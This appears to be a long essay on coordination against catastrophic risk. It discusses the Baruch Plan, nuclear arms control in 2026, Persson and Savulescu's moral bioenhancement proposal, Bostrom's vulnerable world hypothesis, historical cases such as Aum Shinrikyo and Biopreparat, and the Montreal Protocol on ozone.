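Early in 1946 the American government asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its advisers, and Oppenheimer did most of the technical thinking.

The advisers rejected a scheme in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The advisers proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and larger reactors. Inspectors would then not have to judge intent, because a national government would break the agreement simply by running such a plant. The authority would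 spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

In the arms race with countries A and B, a treaty works when *qp* > 1, where *q* is the chance of catching a cheat and *p* is the penalty. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee concentrated on *q*. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch was more interested in *p*. He insisted that punishment be swift and certain, and that the Security Council's permanent members lose their right to veto it. Acheson thought this would wreck any chance of Soviet agreement.

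Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority surveys uranium and takes over dangerous plants | All countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries work out how to supervise the ban |
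| Punishment | By the Security Council, without a veto | By each country's own laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |
| Side exposed in the meantime | Soviet Union | United States |

The Americans feared that if they destroyed their bombs first, the Soviet government would build its own in secret. American society was more open than Soviet society, so an unverified promise would constrain the Americans more. They also saw the bomb as a counterweight to the large Soviet army in Europe.

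The Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors would locate their factories and military sites while the United States still had a monopoly. They expected countries friendly to the United States to have a majority in the new authority, which could then decide how much nuclear power the Soviet economy might have. Without a veto, the same majority could vote to punish the Soviet Union, perhaps by war. Even if the United States eventually destroyed its few bombs, its engineers would still know how to make more, while Soviet engineers would never have made one. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began its first peacetime nuclear tests, which did not calm these fears.

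On 30 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council still had to act on the plan, and the Soviet Union could veto it there. Five days before the vote, Soviet physicists in Moscow had started up their first nuclear reactor.

### Whether agreement was ever possible

Historians still disagree about these events, and much of the dispute concerns what Stalin would have accepted. David Holloway, who used newly available Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans had offered or told him. If so, Baruch's terms hardly mattered, and even the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have put Soviet mines under foreign ownership and admitted foreign inspectors, neither of which Stalin was likely to allow.

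Other historians put more responsibility on Washington. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), described how American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last, which made them less willing to bargain with it. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), stressed the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, which made sharing control politically very difficult. Barton Bernstein had taken a middle position in a 1974 article, arguing that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required.

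Bernstein's view fits both proposals best. Each side offered a plan under which the other would be vulnerable first, and neither could make the transition safe for both. Holloway may be right about Stalin, but Stalin's refusal of Baruch's plan does not show that he would have refused everything, because nobody offered him an arrangement in which both sides gave up something of similar value at each step. However, no one has described an agreement that both governments would clearly have signed in 1946.

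This makes coordination harder to judge. An agreement that both sides kept would have prevented the race, but in 1946 it would have required inspections that Stalin was unwilling to allow. More knowledge of the bomb's effects would not have solved this, since both governments already knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Better motives would have worked if each leader had valued the other country's safety at more than half his own, but that would have been a lot to expect of Stalin or Truman.

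Satellites eventually made agreement easier. From 1960 the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites from orbit, and the Soviet Union could soon photograph American ones. In 1972 the two countries signed their first agreements limiting long-range missiles, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Neither side had to let inspectors in. Satellites raised *q* without any growth in trust, so in this case more power helped to supply a missing part of wisdom. Sagan and Ord describe power mainly as something wisdom has to catch up with, which leaves little room for this kind of help.

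### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The last of the limits that began in 1972, the New START treaty of 2010, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals now have no caps for the first time in more than half a century.

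Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to New START's main limits informally for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty lapsed (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia then said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Trump has since turned the offer down, according to Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

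There is a serious case for letting New START lapse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 after flouting its terms for years, so the United States would only have been binding itself. The treaty also left out China and short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more. CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, a Stanford commentary, says China's arsenal grew from 250 warheads in 2015 to 600 operational ones today, and cites an American forecast of 1,000 by 2030.

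The weakness of this case is that no replacement exists. Satellites can count silos and bombers, but it takes an inspector to check how many warheads a missile carries. An informal promise without inspections is therefore much weaker than the treaty was at its best. Even so, keeping the promise has little downside while both sides observe it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if America started adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might add them faster.

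A treaty between three countries is also harder to design than one between two. Suppose the United States insisted on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States. Russia would then need as many as Russia and China combined, which is possible only if China has none. If all three accepted equal limits, the United States and Russia would have to make very large cuts or allow China to build thousands of weapons. China says the United States and Russia, which each have more than 5,000 warheads, should reduce first, and it refuses to negotiate at this stage.

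The United States has also accused China of secret nuclear tests, according to Dawn's *US urges new ‘three-way nuclear deal’ with Russia and China* (2026). China and Russia have jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, Gulf Today (2026) reported. A shield gives a rival with a small arsenal a reason to build more missiles, because fewer would get through. Asteroid deflection poses a similar difficulty, since a tool built for defence can leave others less safe.

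The wider system of agreements is also in trouble. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and those with them to pursue disarmament. Its members meet every few years to review it, and in 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran over the wording.

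The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 4,000 of them deployed on missiles and aircraft, according to The Wire (2026). The total was roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) finds that states are relying more on these weapons, after decades of efforts to reduce their numbers and role.

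Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. A freeze on missiles and bombers would be the easiest limit to check, since most of them are visible by satellite. The freeze would also hold China's arsenal at a small fraction of the size of the American and Russian ones, much as the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while the Americans were ahead. The United States would have to accept Russia's advantage in short-range weapons for the time being.

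The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on those words in 1985. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

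## Persson and Savulescu's proposal to improve human motives

Nuclear arms control involves a handful of governments, nearly all of which want their countries to survive. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu consider a harder problem, in which technology lets many people cause a catastrophe and a few of them want to. They think people's moral motivation has fallen behind their power, and that scientists should look for biomedical ways to improve that motivation, such as drugs or genetic methods. This is one form of moral enhancement, a term that also covers moral education. Of the four readings of wisdom, theirs puts the most weight on good motives.

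### The argument, premise by premise

Persson and Savulescu's argument starts from the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. On any day, most drivers could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, finds this implausible, pointing to an airline passenger who helped to overpower a bomber in December 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such chances are rare and that nobody can create them at will. Their claim is strongest for extinction, because one act could end human life for good but no single act could guarantee its survival.

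Technology widens this gap. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will gain a similar power, for example through biological weapons or artificial intelligence.

Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral psychology is adapted to the conditions of most of human history, when people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and their tools affected only their surroundings. People therefore care most about family and friends, feel little for strangers and give little weight to the distant future. They also feel less responsible for harm they cause as part of a crowd. All of these weaknesses apply to climate change, since billions of people each cause a tiny part of the damage, which falls mainly on strangers and people not yet born.

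Democracy may not correct for this. Suppose that 10,001 people vote on a policy, and that each independently has a 51% chance of choosing correctly. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, an example of the jury theorem. But if shared biases lower each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more voters makes it even less likely to be right.

Moral education could help, but Persson and Savulescu think it works too slowly. In their view, morality has improved far less than technology, even though people have had the teachings of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates for over two thousand years. They attribute the difference to weakness of will, since people often know what is right but fail to do it.

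Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientists should explore biomedical methods alongside education. They consider altruism and a sense of justice the core moral dispositions and argue, partly from twin studies, that both have a biological basis. They suggest, among other things, making men more like women in empathy and aggression. They accept that the research may come too late or fail. In the 2008 paper where they first made the argument, they went further and said that safe, effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. They had apparently dropped this demand by the time of their book, according to Lewis Coyne (2018) in *An Unfit Future*.

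### Why raising intelligence alone could make matters worse

The 2008 paper was mainly about cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that improve memory and thinking. Cleverer people would speed up science, and the malicious minority would get better weapons before anyone had found a way to improve motives. Cognitive enhancement would therefore increase both knowledge of what technologies do and the know-how that counts as power.

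Persson and Savulescu compared faster scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. They reasoned that people in rich countries already live well, so further progress offers them little compared with what they could lose.

Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), objects that the gains are small only for the fortunate. People who live with disease or failing crops could gain a great deal. Cleverer scientists might also solve problems that threaten everybody, such as climate change, so forgoing cognitive enhancement is itself a risk. Her most awkward point for the proposal is that moral enhancement needs a lot of new science, so slowing science down to wait for better motives would delay those motives too. Gordon and Ragonese make the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022).

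Persson and Savulescu answered this kind of criticism by asking why people cannot have both scientific progress and better motives. Cognitive enhancement could speed up science as long as some of the effort went into improving motives. They had said only that progress was bad "in one respect". This makes their position consistent but abandons most of their warning. If everyone may become cleverer while the search for better motives goes on, safety depends on that search succeeding before somebody misuses the new knowledge.

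### A million people who could each cause a catastrophe

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying. If they decide independently and any attempt succeeds, the chance that nobody tries in a given year is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the yearly risk is about 63%. The table shows how much improving people's motives would reduce this risk.

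| Change in motives | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 90% of people become perfectly safe | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| Everyone becomes 99% less likely to try | 1% | 63% |
| Everyone becomes 99.99% less likely to try | 0.01% | 1% |

Even if a treatment made nine in ten people incapable of mass murder, a catastrophe within the century would still be almost certain. Persson and Savulescu's suggestion about men would reduce the risk less. If men made nine-tenths of the attempts, making them as peaceful as women would cut the number of attempts by 80%, leaving a yearly risk of 18%.

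Who receives the treatment also matters. Suppose all the danger comes from 1,000 of the million people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of trying. The yearly risk is still 63%. Treating a random 90% of the million cuts it to 9.5%, but if treatment is voluntary and those 1,000 people refuse it, the risk doesn't fall at all.

The risk depends on the product of how many people have the power, how likely each is to try to use it, and what share of attempts succeed. Cutting the first two by 90% and the third by 99% would bring the risk down to 1% a century. Moral enhancement could lower the second factor, and it needn't be close to perfect if the other two fall as well.

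### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom starts from a similar worry but looks for the solution in institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

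Nick Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep such a simple secret for long, and among billions of people, hundreds would be willing to destroy a city. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew this before physicists did the research.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. By devastation he means at least 15% of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade,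 which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His four types of vulnerability match three of the readings fairly well.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Good motives, in a few people |
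| Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons | Nuclear arsenals that a first strike could wipe out | Coordination between a few states |
| Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Coordination among billions of people |
| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Knowledge |

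Foresight matters for all four. Bostrom thinks a defence could be needed within days of discovering a vulnerability but take decades to build.

Persson and Savulescu would change the range of motives people have. Bostrom thinks this would do little to protect against malicious individuals. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from them by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to destroy it with a new technology. If one person in a million is willing, there are about 8,000 in the world. The number needed might be anything from one to 8,000, and Bostrom thinks each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, is about equally likely. Halving the total to 4,000 would then prevent disaster only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, and the chance of that is about 8%.

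Better motives would reduce the danger more when it comes from a few states than when it comes from billions of people. An arms race would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. As an example of damage by billions of people, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of their income but ruins civilisation if half of humanity does it. He suspects a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, that would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

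So he turns to the other two features of the default condition, policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would mean an authority able to make every state keep its agreements, including agreements to police its own citizens.

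Bostrom lists many dangers of these remedies. Universal surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show the ideology was wrong. Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but he admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism". More modest measures include background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA. He does not say whether the larger remedies are worth their dangers.

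The same calculation weakens the case for policing as much as the case for moral enhancement. In the example of the million people, a police system that stopped 99% of attempts would still leave a 63% risk of catastrophe over a century. Surveillance also does not restrain the government that runs it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The sect seems to be exactly the kind of group Persson and Savulescu fear, but its history does not suggest that wicked people simply found a weapon.

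The sect began as a yoga school that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s, and it grew to about 10,000 members in Japan. Asahara taught that a final war was coming, and that killing people could save them from accumulating bad karma. In 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working for families who wanted their relatives back, along with his wife and baby son. The next year Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. In June 1994 the sect released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land dispute against it, and killed eight people. The Tokyo attack, which killed at least 13 and injured thousands, was an attempt to head off a police raid.

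Asahara's motives were plainly bad, but his followers' motives are harder to judge. Ikuo Hayashi, one of the men who released the gas in Tokyo, was a heart surgeon who had given up a senior hospital post to join. He confessed after his arrest and expressed remorse. People like him had accepted a doctrine under which murder could be a kindness, and they lived in a closed community that punished doubt. Making such a person more eager to do good might have made him more obedient. Stronger empathy with the passengers in front of him might have stopped him, so the outcome would depend on which motive the treatment strengthened.

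Foresight would have been a more reliable remedy. After the Matsumoto attack, the police spent months suspecting a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had raised the alarm and whose wife was gravely injured. On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of nerve gas near the sect's compound. The police hesitated, partly because the law gave religious organisations strong protection, but they already had the powers they needed to search the compound that winter. A large organisation leaves many clues, however, whereas a lone attacker might leave none until it is too late.

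### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and the Soviet government was one of three chosen to keep its official copies. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began a large expansion of its own weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company and employed perhaps 30,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

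Most of these employees were ordinary scientists, technicians and clerks who did not share Asahara's wish for an apocalypse. The work offered good pay, housing and prestige. Secrecy kept many of them from seeing the whole programme, and those who did see it could tell themselves that they were defending their country. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans also had a secret programme until he toured their sites in December 1991.

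Bad character therefore explains little about most of the staff. They were loyal, and loyalty is a moral disposition, but theirs did not extend to people in other countries. This supports Persson and Savulescu's claim that people care too little about strangers. It also shows a risk of government-controlled moral enhancement, since the Soviet leaders would presumably have chosen to strengthen loyalty.

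The lack of coordination was the more obvious problem. The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons plant looked like a vaccine factory in satellite images, so a country that cheated was unlikely to be caught. Inspections might have exposed the programme and reassured Soviet officials who believed the Americans were cheating. But the Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors, and it is doubtful that it would have accepted them in 1972.

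Better motives could still have helped by making staff more willing to expose the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the work. He was the first senior insider to do so in about 16 years. If the staff had been four times as willing to speak out, the first disclosure might have come after roughly four years. A modest improvement across thousands of people can matter a great deal when one honest person is enough to reveal a secret, although improving most people achieves little when one malicious person is enough to cause a disaster. Pasechnik's disclosure didn't end the programme by itself. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

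### Freedom and control

Harris's main objection to biomedical enhancement is that it threatens freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, Harris argues, people would deserve no credit for behaving well. He prefers education, reasoning and general improvements in thinking. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, and he credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing it. He also doubts that a drug could remove only the bad aversions, because a moral person needs some strong ones, such as revulsion at torture.

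Persson and Savulescu argue that enhancement would not take away people's freedom on either of two views of what freedom is. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, enhancement just makes them choose well more often, as good people already do. If freedom requires that causes leave the choice open, no treatment can be fully effective, so people keep their freedom. This is a good reply to the fear that enhanced people would be robots.

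The two histories make another of Harris's objections more pressing. In *Moral Blindness* (2016) he distinguishes improving people's morality from making them more motivated to be moral. Greater motivation would be dangerous in somebody with Hayashi's beliefs. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say that effective enhancement presupposes moral reasoning, so they do not expect a drug to work without it. But their proposal then depends on reasoning for much of the improvement that education was supposed to be too slow to produce.

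Persson and Savulescu also discuss a thought experiment called the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only those that would lead to atrocities. They think protecting the victims justifies the loss of freedom. Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry* (2014), replies that people are unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. He thinks real technologies for shaping behaviour are much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones. The God Machine would in effect be a version of Bostrom's Panopticon that acts on people's minds, and it raises the same question of who controls it.

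Russell remarked in 1924 that physiologists would have to take a benevolence drug themselves before they would give it to the world's rulers. Alexander Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* (2014) turns this into an objection to the whole project, arguing that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, the people who design and run the programme will be deficient too. Persson and Savulescu admit the difficulty. A commenter on Andersson's post pointed out that it applies equally to schools, because imperfect adults teach children. The objection is therefore too strong as it stands, though a bad lesson is easier to undo than a bad genetic change.

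Coyne disputes Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis, drawing on Jonas, who thought much of the danger came from the ordinary working of modern technology and not chiefly from its misuse. Coyne argues that they treat the ecological crisis as simpler than it is. A person's daily purchases do harm far away through factories, shipping and waste, and the likelihood that someone will use nuclear weapons depends on the military systems around them. If so, improving each person's motives would leave many of these systems in place. Coyne also reads Jonas's essays on bioethics as ruling out a state programme of moral enhancement. He calls it "outlandish" to suggest that enhanced children are unlikely to regret the treatment because they might otherwise have become criminals.

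Persson and Savulescu can reply that people with better motives would also vote for different systems. Bostrom similarly suggests that even if slightly kinder people could not prevent a catastrophe directly, they might cooperate more and so support stronger institutions. This is probably the best case for their proposal, and education or social reform could serve the same purpose.

### Whether moral enhancement works

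In their book, Persson and Savulescu conceded that nobody had found a biomedical method whose effects were precise enough. Philosophers had nevertheless written a great deal about whether to use one. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles in their paper, *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), which Savulescu co-wrote. The researchers gave 151 healthy adults a single dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin), atomoxetine or a placebo. About 90 minutes later, each person privately rolled a die 25 times and reported the results, with a chance of earning £1 for every winning roll. Honest reports should show wins about half the time, so the researchers could detect lying in a group without identifying individual liars. People who had taken methylphenidate lied less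 than those who had taken the placebo, and changes in mood or attention did not explain the difference.

People take methylphenidate to think better, so this result blurs the line between cognitive and moral enhancement. Fenton and Harris may welcome it, since one drug might provide a little of both. But Kappes and colleagues describe a small earlier study of 22 boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which found that the drug increased cheating in some of them. Another drug, which reduces dopamine activity, made men more selfish and women less so.

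Other work is less promising. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (2025) reports that finding from a placebo-controlled trial of the common anti-anxiety drug. *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain* (2026) cites experiments in which changing activity in part of the prefrontal cortex altered people's resistance to bribery. Such findings support the premise that moral behaviour has a biological basis that scientists can influence, but they don't show that anyone can reliably improve moral behaviour. *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) argues that serious attempts to do so would almost inevitably make some motives worse.

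These experiments are very far removed from the danger. Kappes and colleagues designed their study to detect a change of about six percentage points in reported wins of small sums after one dose. In the example of the million people, the chance that anyone attempts mass murder would have to fall by 99.99%. No trial could measure an effect on behaviour that rare. Kappes and colleagues also excluded people with a history of mental illness or illicit drug use, so their study provides little evidence about the people who might worry Persson and Savulescu most.

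## The ozone layer: a danger that was brought under control

If some dangers grow because people lack wisdom, we should find that those who reduced a danger supplied some of the missing wisdom. The usual example of such a success is the protection of the ozone layer.

### A safe gas and where it went

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are barely toxic. He demonstrated this in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers then used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and annual production reached nearly a million tonnes by the early 1970s.

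The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find the gas CFC-11 in the air. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, recalled in his Nobel lecture that Lovelock found roughly as much of it there as industry had ever made. Lovelock saw no hazard in this. Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina wondered what would eventually destroy the gas.

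Molina and Rowland found that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break down CFCs. The molecules drift up for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and release chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a harmless compound. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so their paper, published in June 1974, predicted widespread harm. Because CFCs last for decades, the harm would continue long after production stopped.

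Others had come close to the idea. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle. Harold Johnston of Berkeley warned that supersonic airliners would release these oxides, but he told Physics Today (1995) that by the time he finished his study, Congress had already decided against American ones.

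### The Antarctic hole

American shoppers began avoiding spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs from most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but most other countries did little. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its prediction of the eventual ozone loss, from about 16% in 1979 to 2 to 4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

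Two months later, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a loss. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as probable errors.

The ozone hole formed because the Antarctic stratosphere gets extremely cold in winter. Clouds form there, and on their surfaces harmless chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight splits apart in spring. A ring of wind called the polar vortex keeps the cold air in place. Susan Solomon, an American chemist, proposed this kind of explanation in 1986, and scientists flying through the hole in August and September 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

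According to the Nobel Prize press release, the negotiations had no real urgency until Farman's discovery of the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Both accounts may be right, since the hole could have worried ministers and voters without being used as an argument in the negotiations.

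### Whether the danger was existential

Ozone loss was clearly a global danger, but no one seems to have made a detailed case that it was an existential one. The speaker at the Nobel Prize ceremony called stratospheric ozone "a prerequisite for life". That description fits life on land better, because life existed in the sea for more than a billion years before the Earth had much ozone. Even on land, it applies only to the loss of nearly all the ozone.

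In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production grew unchecked by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and the summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that without the treaty the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, both because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases and because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have stored less carbon. Famine would have been a serious possibility in such a world. But people could have sheltered from the sun, and the damage would have worsened over decades, giving them time to decide to act.

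Environmental scientists have also proposed a safe limit for ozone loss. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* gives the limit as 5% below the pre-industrial level and reports that ozone is now about halfway to it. The limit marks the edge of familiar conditions, so crossing it would be far less serious than extinction.

### The Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, a group of bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. The delegates signed two weeks before scientists announced the main results of the Antarctic flights.

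Halving emissions would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last so long that the amount in the air would have kept rising, though more slowly. But the treaty allowed its members to tighten the limits as the evidence improved, without negotiating a new treaty. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 rich countries moved the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every country has now joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

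### Why agreement paid

The US Environmental Protection Agency compared the costs and benefits of the original treaty for Americans. Its figures, in 1985 dollars, became well known through the work of the economist Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

| Who makes the cuts | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries in the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
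| The United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future. The estimate is uncertain, but the United States would still have broken even by acting alone if the benefits had been 65 times smaller. Whatever other countries did, the United States, the largest economy, did better by cutting its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas countries A and B in the arms race each did better by building weapons.

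Smaller countries had less reason to act alone. The cost of a country's cuts depends on how much CFC it gives up, while the benefit to its own citizens depends on that amount multiplied by its population. If the costs and benefits were otherwise the same as in America, the benefits of cutting alone would have exceeded the costs only for a country with more than 21/1,373, or about 1.5%, of the American population. In 1987 that was nearly 4 million people. A country of one million would have spent almost four dollars for every dollar of benefit. Poor countries had still less reason to act, because they had less money to spend on health and many of their people had dark skin, which protects against most skin cancers.

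The treaty's members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and later stopped buying goods that contained CFCs from them. An outside country therefore lost customers and suppliers, and a chemical company could not easily escape the limits by moving its factories to one. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive.

The other inducement was money. China and India wanted help with the cost of switching, so in 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, starting with up to $240 million over three years. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. By the Environmental Protection Agency's figures, other countries' cuts were worth about $2,200 billion to the United States, far more than its share of the fund. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

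It also helped that a small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of them, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont had fought regulation in the 1970s and shelved much of its research on substitutes around 1980, because nobody would pay more for a new gas while the old one was cheap and legal. Once limits looked likely, DuPont could expect to profit from substitutes, and a global treaty would bind its European rivals too. It backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

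### Cheating, detection and the state of recovery

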